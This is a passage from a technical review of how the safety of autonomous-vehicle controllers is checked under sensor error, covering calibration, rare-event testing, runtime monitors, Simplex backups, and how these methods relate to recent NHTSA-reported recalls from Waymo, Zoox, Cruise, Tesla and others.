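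| Target coverage | Clearance predicted from | Amount subtracted | Plans with guaranteed clearance | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | One predicted future | 1.43 m | 68.7% | 93.3% |
| 90% | Average of the worst 10% of predicted futures | 0.03 m | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| 95% | One predicted future | 3.66 m | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| 95% | Average of the worst 10% of predicted futures | 0.24 m | 84.0% | 97.3% |

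A cautious prediction needs little correction, so more plans have a guaranteed clearance. The coverage is valid whether or not the prediction is cautious, because the calibration accounts for prediction errors.

Chang and Ahmed's theorem covers every plan in a session at once, but their experiment evaluated only one plan per session, so the experiment is weak evidence about long drives. The other road users also followed their recorded paths, so they couldn't react to the car. In a separate simulation where the car's choices affected what happened next, Chang and Ahmed used an uncalibrated rule and claimed no guarantee.

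### When conditions change

Conformal bounds can fail badly when new data differ from the calibration data. For example, *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict kidney disease, with a target coverage of 90%. Four reached the target on data from the original source, but none exceeded 25% coverage on patients from another source.

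Even when new frames come from the same source as the calibration frames, a bound can meet its average coverage and still fail consistently in one condition. If 5% of the calibration frames come from heavy rain, a 95% bound could fail in every rainy frame and still have the promised coverage. Such a bound would fail throughout a drive in heavy rain.

Ries and colleagues tested one form of change by running a detector on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Coverage stayed between 69% and 72%, but the calibration errors also came from the new dataset. The result therefore shows that calibrating on data from an unfamiliar setting can compensate for the change, but not whether calibration from the original setting would carry over.

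When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the correction for a single predicted future was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh and 2.70 m in Singapore. Each city had only 50 calibration sessions, and a few large errors caused the Singapore figure. Still, a carmaker that calibrated only in Pittsburgh would have had no warning of such errors.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes such as heavy rain or snow. Its method measures how closely a detected object resembles, in the network's internal representation, the objects that the detector found correctly in training, and adjusts the stated uncertainty accordingly. This gave more accurate uncertainty estimates than standard calibration for both a camera and a lidar detector, in familiar and in changed conditions. However, the method does not guarantee any coverage.

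A new controller can also invalidate a bound, even on the same road. If it follows other vehicles more closely or takes bends faster, the car encounters views that were rare in the recordings. Engineers would then have to recalibrate with the new controller in the loop.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

*Rare-event verification* needs fewer runs than plain sampling because it makes failures more likely in the simulations and then corrects the estimate to compensate. In *importance sampling*, for example, a program might draw a certain large error 100 times as often as it really occurs and count each resulting failure as a hundredth of a failure. If the program favours the wrong errors, the estimate can be less accurate than one from plain sampling.

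Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, approach failure in stages. They tested their method on a simulated car that a neural network drives through merging traffic. The network receives 240 lidar distances at each of 200 time steps, each with its own random error, for a total of 48,000 noise variables. The car had to collect enough reward for its progress and avoid staying below 18 m/s for more than a few steps.

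The method ranks runs by their robustness value, the margin by which they meet or break the requirement. It starts with ordinary random runs and picks a threshold that about half of them fall below. It then generates new runs that all lie below this threshold, picks a lower threshold in the same way, and repeats until the threshold reaches failure. The failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that fall below the threshold at each stage. If each fraction is one half, eight stages correspond to a probability of about 0.4%, and 20 stages to about one in a million.

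To generate a new run below the current threshold, the program takes the noise w₀ from a run that is already there and draws fresh noise w₁. It then tries mixtures of the form

w₀ cos θ + w₁ sin θ.

Mixing two independent draws of zero-mean Gaussian noise with weights cos θ and sin θ gives noise with the same distribution, because cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. The program simulates the car with the mixtures for several values of θ to estimate which values keep the run below the threshold, then picks one of those at random. For other noise distributions, a trained network converts Gaussian noise into the required kind.

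Scher and colleagues estimated a failure probability of 0.5% from 13,449 simulations. The same number of plain random runs gave 0.4%, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. Their method had no advantage here because they deliberately chose a failure common enough for plain sampling to check. It should help more with rarer failures. In an artificial problem with a known probability of 3.6 in a million, it still produced usable estimates, while some of the plain-sampling experiments never hit the target region.

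The noise that caused failures fell into three groups. In one, the car missed its reward target, mainly because it collided. In another, it slowed down too much, for instance by staying behind a car it should have overtaken. In the third, it did both. The 0.5% is therefore not a crash probability. One likely cause of the failures is phantom objects, which noise can create and which may make the car brake or swerve into another vehicle.

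The method did worse on a harder test, in which a model plane with a noisy control surface lands on a wire. It estimated a failure probability of 0.026%, while 50,000 plain runs gave 0.13%. An estimate five times too low is dangerous because it makes the controller look safer than it is. Scher and colleagues prove a bound only on how far the estimate can lie above the true probability. The bound also assumes independent samples, and they leave a bound for non-linear systems to future work.

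The method requires a known noise distribution that doesn't depend on the state of the car. Measured position errors grow with distance, so a realistic version would need a better noise model. If the assumed noise omits slow drift, the estimated probability won't account for it, no matter how many runs are used.

### Searching for a failure

*Falsification* searches for a single run that breaks the requirement and does not estimate probabilities. Scher and colleagues name S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI as widely used tools. The user supplies a simulation, the ranges of the inputs that may vary, and a requirement in temporal logic. An optimiser then changes the inputs to lower the robustness value. A negative value means the run violates the requirement.

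For example, suppose the oscillating car-following controller has to keep the gap above 17 m for 80 s, with a target of 20 m, and the optimiser may choose any gap error of up to 1 m. A constant error gives a robustness value of 1.5 m. If the error switches between +1 and −1 m every 12 s, the value falls to 1.1 m. If it switches every 16 s, the value falls to −0.1 m, so the controller fails. The optimiser can try a range of switching times in a few dozen runs, while independent random errors would practically never produce this pattern.

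The same case shows how a search can miss a failure. No history of errors within the bound breaks the requirement in the first minute, so a search limited to one-minute runs would find no failure even though the controller is unsafe on a longer drive. An optimiser can also settle on a *local minimum*, where every small change to the inputs raises the robustness value although a very different input would cause a crash. Techniques such as simulated annealing and genetic algorithms reduce this risk but require more computation. In the least-noise study, two simple attacks on the cart controller missed failures that an exact search had found at much lower noise.

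The first violation an optimiser finds may be extremely unlikely. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure instead. It trains an algorithm by trial and error to choose noise that makes the car fail, with higher scores for more probable noise.

Suppose position errors are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the car crashes after either a single 3 m error or ten successive 0.75 m errors. The ten smaller errors are about 850 times as likely as the single large one, so an engineer should probably look at the sequence of smaller errors first. Real errors also persist from frame to frame, which makes such a sequence even more likely.

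A violation found by a search proves that the controller can fail in the model searched, because anyone can replay the run. The real car may behave differently. In a track experiment cited by Habeeb and colleagues, some runs that failed in simulation were safe on the track. A search that finds no violation, even after millions of runs, doesn't prove that the controller is safe unless the method accounts for every input it didn't try.

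### Deliberate interference with sensors

People can also cause sensor errors on purpose, and these errors need not resemble ordinary noise in size or pattern. In the highway-following experiments, for example, the attacks made the perception system miss the lead vehicle entirely. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, cite one study in which a specially designed patch on the road could make vehicles leave their lane, and another in which altered inputs continuously caused steering errors. They note that such studies still focus mainly on perception and give no formal bounds on the whole vehicle's behavior.

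Wang and colleagues propose treating interference as a bounded change to the sensor input. Their method computes how far this change can shift the estimated state, and then which states the vehicle can reach. The analysis covers even a clever attacker, as long as the change stays within the bound and the perception network would have been accurate on the unchanged input. If another vehicle disappears from perception, the error falls outside any reasonable bound on position error. A bound large enough to include it would require the car to always behave as if an unseen vehicle might be directly ahead.

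Sampling gives even less protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose errors at random. A pattern that occurs once in a billion runs under random noise may be easy to produce on purpose. A conformal bound also fails, because readings under attack aren't exchangeable with ordinary recordings. A proof for all errors up to ε still holds against an attacker who stays below ε. For larger disturbances, the carmaker needs separate evidence that the car can detect the interference or stop safely without the affected sensor.

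## Checking safety from noisy readings while the car drives

Most of the evidence described so far is produced before the drive, and it no longer applies if a sensor error exceeds its bound or another driver does something the model left out. *Runtime monitoring* adds a check during the drive. A program reads the sensors, evaluates a safety requirement and reports that the requirement holds, that the car has violated it, or that it can't determine which from the readings. The simplest monitors need no model of the controller, so they also work for neural networks that are too large to verify.

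Suppose a following car must keep a gap of at least 5 m, and its gap readings may be off by up to 1 m. A monitor that treats the readings as exact can miss a violation, such as when the true gap is 4.6 m but the reading is 5.4 m. It can also raise a false alarm, such as when the true gap is 5.4 m but the reading is 4.6 m.

A verdict can also be undecided because the run isn't over. Robustness is the margin by which a run meets or breaks a requirement, and Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, 2015) calculate the range of robustness values that an unfinished run can still reach. If the gap must stay above 5 m for 10 s and the smallest gap so far is 7.2 m, the final value can't exceed 2.2 m but could still be negative. Once the gap falls to 4.5 m, the highest possible value is −0.5 m and the violation is final. Stopping simulations at that point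 saved 10% to 20% of the computing time in most of their experiments. Their method assumes exact readings.

### Ranges instead of readings

*Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) introduces *interval signal temporal logic*, which replaces each reading with a range that contains the true value. The program then evaluates the formula twice, once with the lower ends of the ranges and once with the upper ends, to get the two ends of a final range. A "not" in the formula changes the signs of both ends and swaps them. If the final range is entirely zero or above, the requirement holds. If it is entirely below zero, the car has violated the requirement. Otherwise the verdict is "undefined".

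If the required gap is 5 m and each reading can be off by up to 1 m, readings of 7.2, 6.3 and 5.4 m give margins of 1.2 to 3.2 m, 0.3 to 2.3 m and −0.6 to 1.4 m. The "always" operator takes the smallest lower end and the smallest upper end of these ranges. The result is −0.6 to 1.4 m, which is undefined because it includes both safe and unsafe margins. If the next reading is 3.9 m, the result becomes −2.1 to −0.1 m, so the car has definitely violated the requirement.

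Baird and colleagues prove that the computed range contains the true signal's robustness value, so a definite verdict is correct whenever the error bounds hold. The requirement can also contain ranges. This would suit a safe distance that depends on how hard the car ahead can brake, which the rear car doesn't know exactly.

Their hardware experiment used a miniature blimp that flew between four points around a forbidden square. Whenever the blimp was inside the square, it had to leave within 3 s and then stay out for 2 s. Its speed also had to be at most 2 m/s at some moment in every 3 s. They allowed for errors of 2 cm in each position coordinate and 7.5 cm/s in each speed component, and analysed the flight afterwards. The blimp regularly broke the combined requirement. Each step took 7.3 ms to evaluate, compared with 3.5 ms for exact readings. The flight had five steps per second, so an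 onboard monitor could have kept up.

The computed range can be wider than necessary because the program evaluates each part of a formula separately. In a simulated control task, the range was exact in 107 of 119 steps and at most 10% too wide in 116. Computing the exact range took about ten times as long.

### Separating a constant offset from fresh noise

Error ranges don't capture any connection between successive errors. *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2022) follows ISO 5725 in splitting each error into an unknown constant offset and noise that takes a new value for each reading.

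Suppose a quantity x must stay between 2 and 5, and the offset and the noise are each at most 0.5 in either direction. A sensor returns 5.8 and later 1.3.

| Reading | Possible true values | Verdict from this reading alone | Offset needed for x to have been safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 | 4.8 to 6.8 | Undecided | At least 0.3 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 to 2.3 | Undecided | At most −0.2 |

If x was safe at the first reading, it was at most 5, so the offset and the noise must add up to at least 0.8. The noise is at most 0.5, so the offset must be at least 0.3. By the same reasoning, x was safe at the second reading only if the offset is negative. No single offset satisfies both conditions, so x left the permitted range at least once, although the monitor can't determine when. Better estimates of x at each moment wouldn't help, because the ranges in the table are already as narrow as the error bounds allow.

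The split can help a monitor that checks whether a car stays between two lane markings, because an offset that makes one reading look safer makes a reading on the other side look less safe. It doesn't help a monitor that only checks whether the gap stays above 5 m, because the offset most favourable to one reading is the most favourable to all of them. The verdict is therefore the same as with ranges.

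Separating offset from noise also helps when a monitor calculates with its readings. As with neural networks, interval arithmetic overstates the error when the same unknown appears twice. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each unknown error its own symbol. Suppose a car estimates its closing speed from two gap readings taken one second apart, and the offset and the noise are each at most 0.5 m. Interval arithmetic gives an error of up to 2 m/s. But the offset is the same in both readings and cancels in the subtraction, so the true limit is 1 m/s.

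The 2022 method encodes the readings, the error bounds and the requirement as one system of linear inequalities and logical conditions. A solver then checks whether any possible history of true values that fits the readings meets the requirement, and whether any violates it. If none meets it, the violation is certain. If none violates it, the requirement holds. If some meet it and others violate it, the verdict is "inconclusive".

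*A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* proves that this monitor is *exact*: it always finishes, its definite verdicts are correct, and it returns "inconclusive" only when the readings allow both answers. The proof covers requirements built from linear expressions and evaluated at discrete time steps. A second theorem extends the result to systems whose motion follows linear equations with a bounded disturbance, where the monitor can use the equations to infer what happens at times without readings.

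The problem is NP-complete, but the proof uses readings so noisy that they carry no information, and according to the paper, nobody would invest in such sensors. On a small example with two variables, five time steps and two readings, one solver took about 300 ms and another took 9.4 ms on a faster processor. The example shows little about how much the readings contribute, because with the stated disturbance of at most 0.1, the monitored value almost reverses its sign within the five steps and would have broken its limit whatever the sensor showed.

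### Where the error bounds come from

In the published reviews of *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, the main objection came from a reviewer who asked how anyone knows that half of the error is offset and half is noise, and whether the method is still sound if those numbers are guesses. The paper's answer is, in effect, that sensor data sheets routinely list limits for both. It treats the data sheet as a contract between the sensor's maker and the monitor's designer, and every verdict holds only if the sensor's error stays within those limits.

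This position is reasonable for a simple distance sensor but weaker for a car's estimate of another vehicle's location, which also contains detector and tracker errors that no sensor data sheet covers. The verdict can also depend heavily on the split. If the noise in the example could reach 0.75 instead of 0.5, an offset of 0.05 would explain both readings and x might have been safe throughout. x might also have been safe throughout if the offset drifted from 0.5 to −0.5 between the two readings, as it might when a sensor warms up. The interval method would still be right despite this drift, because it assumes only that the total error never exceeds 1.

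### Keeping up with the sensors

Every reading adds an unknown noise value, so an exact monitor needs more and more memory during a drive. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of unknowns by merging them. The set of values that are possible given the readings so far forms a zonotope, the shape that many reachability tools use, and the monitor replaces it with a slightly larger zonotope that has fewer generators.

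They tested this on a simulated robot that works out its position by adding up noisy accelerations. Over ten runs of 1,000 steps, the best merging method had a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, compared with 6.6% when the program merged everything into a box. In their timing test, every method took less than 0.1 ms per reading. Errors build up in such a position estimate, so checking safety would probably be easier with a monitor that measures the gap to another car directly.

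The monitor raises an alarm when the share of the possible range beyond the limit exceeds a chosen threshold. At thresholds of 50% or less, merging never removes an alarm that the exact calculation would have raised, and at 50% or more, it never adds an extra alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed violations.

Even with the noise merged, a later reading can reveal more about the offset and change the verdict on an earlier moment. The *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring* study includes a warehouse robot whose live monitor, with a share of 65%, raised no alarm at two suspicious points. Analyzing the complete recording proved a violation, because the first point required a positive calibration error and the second ruled one out.

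Like the 2022 method, that analysis uses a solver. The 2022 method's inventors had expected it to be practical in real time even for larger problems, but in a later test on a recording of about 5,500 events from a real car, the solver hadn't finished after an hour. Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore measured its speed on only the first 200 events. The merging monitor processed the whole recording in 0.11 s on average. It had to decide whether the drive met the legal conditions for an emissions test, one of which limits driving above 145 km/h to 3% of highway driving time. The car had often driven at close to 140 km/h, so even small errors in the measured speed could leave the monitor unable to confirm that the drive was valid.

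### Warning before a violation

A monitor that reports a gap of less than 5 m may report it too late to prevent a crash. A *predictive monitor* uses a model of the vehicle to raise the alarm earlier. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) describes a monitor that raises the alarm as soon as no sequence of commands can still satisfy the requirement. Before the run, a program works backwards from the end of the task and stores, for each step and each stage of progress, the states from which the requirement can still be satisfied. During the run, the monitor only checks whether the current state is among them.

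They prove that this monitor never raises a false alarm and never misses a real one, provided that the model is exact and the monitor receives the exact state. They simulated two cases, the temperature of a building and a robot that had to visit one area within six seconds and stay in another for two seconds. In one run of the robot case, the monitor raised the alarm at the fourth step, when the robot could no longer do both in time.

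For a car, this alarm comes too late, because by definition no command can then prevent the violation. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so the monitor would raise the alarm just below 25 m. If the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, the car needs another 6 m. If the distance reading may also be off by 1 m and the speed reading by 1 m/s, the alarm has to come at a measured distance of 34.9 m. If the obstacle is actually 1 m farther away and the car 1 m/s slower than measured, the car would brake 7.6 m earlier than it needed to. Sensor error therefore causes some unnecessary alarms even when the vehicle model is perfect. The online verification that Althoff and Dolan tested on a Cadillac avoids late alarms by approving a plan only if it ends in a safe stop.

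### What the car does on an alarm

The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha pioneered, pairs a capable but unverifiable controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the car leaves the region from which that controller can keep it safe.

The larger the sensor error, the closer to the lane centre the monitor must switch from the capable controller to its backup. Suppose a neural network steers the lane-keeping car, and the verified rule with a gain of 0.2 is the backup. The backup keeps the car in its lane from anywhere within 0.85 m of the centre line. If the network can move the car by up to 0.1 m between checks, the monitor must switch once the car might be more than 0.75 m from the centre. That means switching at a reading of 0.25 m if readings can be off by up to 0.5 m, or at 0.65 m if they can be off by at most 0.1 m.

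In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this room by choosing among several verified backups during operation. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a controller that had learned by imitation. They also note that the main alternative, filters that correct each command, can cause chattering, in which the command switches rapidly back and forth.

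The same arrangement works for perception. *Perception Simplex*, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) extend in *Synergistic Simplex*, runs a simple lidar program alongside the learned detector. The simple program is certain to detect any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is its distance and the constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program. The car's maximum speed is the highest from which it can stop within the detection distance. If, for example, k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 m, the program detects a 0.5 m obstacle from 40 m away. A car that responds in 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s² can travel at up to 16 m/s (58 km/h) and still stop within that distance.

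When the learned detector misses such an obstacle, Perception Simplex can only stop the car. Bansal and colleagues' system first sends the violated safety limits back to the learned planner and requests a new plan. The car stops or takes another verified action only if the new plan also fails the check. They prove that every action chosen this way is safe if the check never approves an unsafe action, the car starts in a state where a safe action is available, and every safe action leads to another such state. They also derive conditions under which the verified part may use some learned outputs, such as lane boundaries, although safety standards normally forbid this.

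A backup that relies on the same faulty sensor as the main controller offers little protection. If a lidar's mounting has shifted, the controller, the monitor and the backup may all place the car ahead in the wrong lane. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists shared sensors, power supplies, processors and timing among the things a safety case must examine. The safety case must also show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the backup can keep the vehicle safe from then on.

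### Vehicle tests and false alarms

Recent tests show that monitors can run on cheap hardware. Quansah and Bonnah (2026) ran their monitor, *SENTIL*, on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, in a physical autonomous vehicle. SENTIL checked 60 requirements 85 times a second during a two-hour drive and never missed a deadline. It fits a probability distribution to recorded sensor errors, draws many possible true signals for each new reading, and uses them to estimate the probability that the car meets each requirement.

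In a 15-minute simulated drive with the Apollo software, the car had to have at least a 99% chance of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds. At a busy junction the estimated chance fell to 94%, although the car was still within its fixed limit for sideways error. The car slowed down and left more room, and the estimate recovered within 1.8 s. Nobody can tell from this one event whether a collision would have followed. The estimate is also accurate only if the fitted distribution is.

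The monitor in *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), based on tests of a real vehicle in a restricted area, is much simpler. It switches off the automation and warns the safety driver if the speed exceeds 40 km/h, or if the steering angle exceeds 175° at more than 25.2 km/h. This response depends on the safety driver paying attention.

False alarms matter because an unnecessary stop on a motorway is itself dangerous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) weighs the safety a monitor adds against the availability it takes away. In *LSRE* (2025), a learned monitor for risky traffic situations raised false alarms in 8.29% of frames during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. Filtering the output over time reduced this to 0.98%. At ten frames a second, that would still be about 350 frames with false alarms an hour. Filtering can also delay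 a genuine alarm.

Counting separate alarms is more informative than counting frames. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares monitors at 0.5, 1 and 2 false alarms per minute on recorded drives. At 30 m/s, one false alarm per minute is one every 1.8 km, which is far too often for a car that stops each time. According to the study, its 50 minutes of test data are too short to measure a more useful rate, such as one per hour.

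Carmakers can collect the missing hours from cars already on the road. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the approach behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3. It treats frequent *minimal-risk manoeuvres*, such as automatic safe stops, as a safety problem in themselves, and gives the example of a dedicated team that works around the clock to analyse every such manoeuvre across the customer fleet.

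## Crashes, recalls and safety standards

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its driving software must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. These reports describe what went wrong, so they help show which failures a proof with bounded sensor error could have prevented. The remedy is usually a software update, and a recall often covers a whole fleet because its cars all run the same software.

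### Wrong predictions

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and take the rear section with it. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late.

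This can happen even with perfect position readings. If a bus brakes at 3 m/s² and the software predicts a constant speed, the predicted position is 6 m too far ahead after two seconds. The RSS rules avoid this mistake because they assume the vehicle ahead may brake hard at any moment. With the values from the motorway example, a car that follows a bus at 10 m/s needs a gap of 14.1 m. In the Cruise crash, however, the bus had just moved into the car's lane, so the gap may have been too short from the start. The safe-distance proof doesn't cover that case. Cruise's filing includes neither the gap nor the speeds.

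In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. The second shows that failures in a fleet aren't independent, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation.

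A worst-case prediction like Althoff and Dolan's might have prevented these collisions, but it also depends on assumptions about traffic. They assume that other vehicles don't reverse, and this pickup was travelling tail first. To drop that assumption before a collision, their program would have to detect which way the pickup was facing.

In April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a passenger car. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h). When a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could predict that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane, and plan a path that left no time to react. A reachable set for the other car would have included both stopping and continuing, so a plan verified against it would have been safe in either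 case.

More cautious predictions can also cause crashes. In another filing, Zoox describes a motorcycle in San Francisco that approached quickly from behind, moving between lanes. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) reports that two incidents led to that recall.

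### Missed objects and misjudged situations

NHTSA has investigated crashes in poor visibility that involved Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD relies on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect that glare or airborne particles had impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. In several of them, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

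NHTSA upgraded its investigation into Tesla's FSD system in March 2026 but had not ordered a recall at that point. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

A bound on position error doesn't help with a vehicle that the software hasn't detected. Detection range also matters, as does how quickly the software recognises that its range is too short. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for data on both. It requested the maximum detection distance and the accuracy of relative-speed measurements in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, as well as the time between an obstruction coming into view and the software recognising it.

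An engineer could use such figures to set a speed limit for each condition, just as Perception Simplex sets one from its lidar's detection distance. If fog cut the 40 m detection distance in that example to 20 m, the limit would fall from 16 m/s to 10.8 m/s (39 km/h).

Other cases also involved stopped or slow vehicles. In *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, Lambert (2026) reports that all five crashes involving openpilot, another driver-assistance program, were into stopped vehicles. That pattern would fit missed detections, but the investigation is still open and the cause isn't established. Rivian recalled cars after its highway-assistance software misclassified a slow vehicle and the driver failed to keep control (Parashuraman and Singh Pardesi, 2025). By July 2026, Rivian had updated 24,150 of 24,214 cars, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report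 25V585* (2026).

In May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox car in San Francisco and fell next to it. The car then began to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the software could stop detecting a person lying in certain places next to the car. A year later, another Zoox car drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, which the software may fail to detect, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

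Sometimes the software detects an object but misjudges the danger of hitting it. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) attributes the crash to a combination of the low "damage score" the perception software had given the pole and the lack of a hard road edge around it on the map. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a safety blog post, asks how such a score got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It attributes them to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them, but doesn't give the number of collisions for each cause.

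Several recent recalls concern how cars handled whole driving situations. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into motorway construction zones on three days in April and May 2026. Some cars drove past ramp closure signs and others drove between cones, either because the software didn't recognise the zone or because it prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected potentially impassable flood water and slowed down but kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing.

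These problems continued into November 2026. NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed motorway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

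Avride's recall of August 2026 is the case most relevant to safe-distance proofs. According to NHTSA (2026), Avride's software could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) recounts that the regulator cited 21 incidents when it opened its investigation in May.

| Case | Number recalled | Remedy | Kind of error |
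|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, bus | 300 | Software update within two days | Wrong prediction |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | Software update by 12 January 2024 | Wrong prediction |
| Zoox, car in driveway | 270 | Software update by 17 April 2025 | Wrong prediction |
| Zoox, fallen rider | 270 | Software update on 21 May 2025 | Missed object |
| Zoox, smoke | 105 | Software update on 15 July 2026 | Missed hazard |
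| Rivian, slow vehicle | 24,214 | Software update sent to the cars | Wrong classification |
| Waymo, utility pole | 672 | New software and map by 6 June 2024 | Wrong model of the pole and road |
| Waymo, gates and chains | 1,212 | Software update by 26 December 2024 | Missed object or wrong response |
| Waymo, construction zones | 3,871 | Better recognition and lower speeds by 29 June 2026 | Missed situation or wrong priority |
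| Waymo, flood | 3,791 | No driving where floods are likely, until a final remedy is ready | Wrong decision |
| Avride, lane changes | 223 | Software update | Unsafe manoeuvre, sensing error unknown |

### Would a certificate have helped?

None of the stated causes is a small position error or a data delay. This supports the view that certificates against bounded noise address only a small share of real failures. A proof that a car tolerates half a metre of error does not cover a pole that the software treats as harmless, or smoke that obscures the view of both the camera and the driver.

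But recalls are a biased sample for judging how much sensor error matters, because they include only failures that developers' existing precautions didn't prevent. If developers already leave enough margin for ordinary sensor error, such error will rarely cause a crash, but that wouldn't show that the margin is unnecessary.

A proof can also rule out failures that road testing is unlikely to reveal. The slowly switching 1 m error that makes the acceleration controller oscillate might not occur in millions of kilometres of driving, but a worst-case calculation includes it.

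The number of these failures that a certificate would cover depends mostly on its assumptions about other vehicles. If it assumes the software's predictions are correct and allows only for sensor noise, it covers none of the collisions with the bus, the towed pickup and the car in the driveway. If it allows for every movement other vehicles could make within stated limits, it could cover all three, provided the car detects the other vehicle in time and starts with enough room. For these crashes, a cautious assumption about how other vehicles brake and turn would have helped more than a smaller ε.

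### What the records leave out

The stated causes are mostly the companies' own accounts. Waymo's reports on the pickup, the pole and the gates list the cause as "not reported", so the only explanation is in the description of the defect. None of the reports on these cases includes the sensor log that would show how far the sensed position was from the true one. Even the regulator has to ask for such data, as it did when it wrote to Tesla requesting vehicle logs, videos and reconstructions of the planned path. Without this data, nobody outside the company can tell whether a metre of position error made a wrong prediction worse.

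Companies also differ in what they record. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility. Near misses are largely absent from the public record because the regulator's standing order requires reports of crashes. Some would provide useful evidence about ε, such as when a car misjudges the position of the vehicle ahead and brakes just in time.

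Fleet-wide crash figures don't fill this gap. Espeland (2026), in a presentation for NHTSA, analyses 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system was active within the 30 seconds before impact. Espeland reports descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims. The count includes crashes of any cause and has no comparison group of human drivers. A low crash rate would be good evidence that a fleet is safe overall, but it wouldn't show whether that safety came from accurate perception, generous following distances or careful choice of routes.

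### What safety standards ask for

The main standards require developers to investigate sensor error and justify how they handle it, but largely leave the choice of method open. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Low sun that blinds a working camera is a typical example. Developers have to identify such *triggering conditions*, test the known ones, search for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no universal limit on position error.

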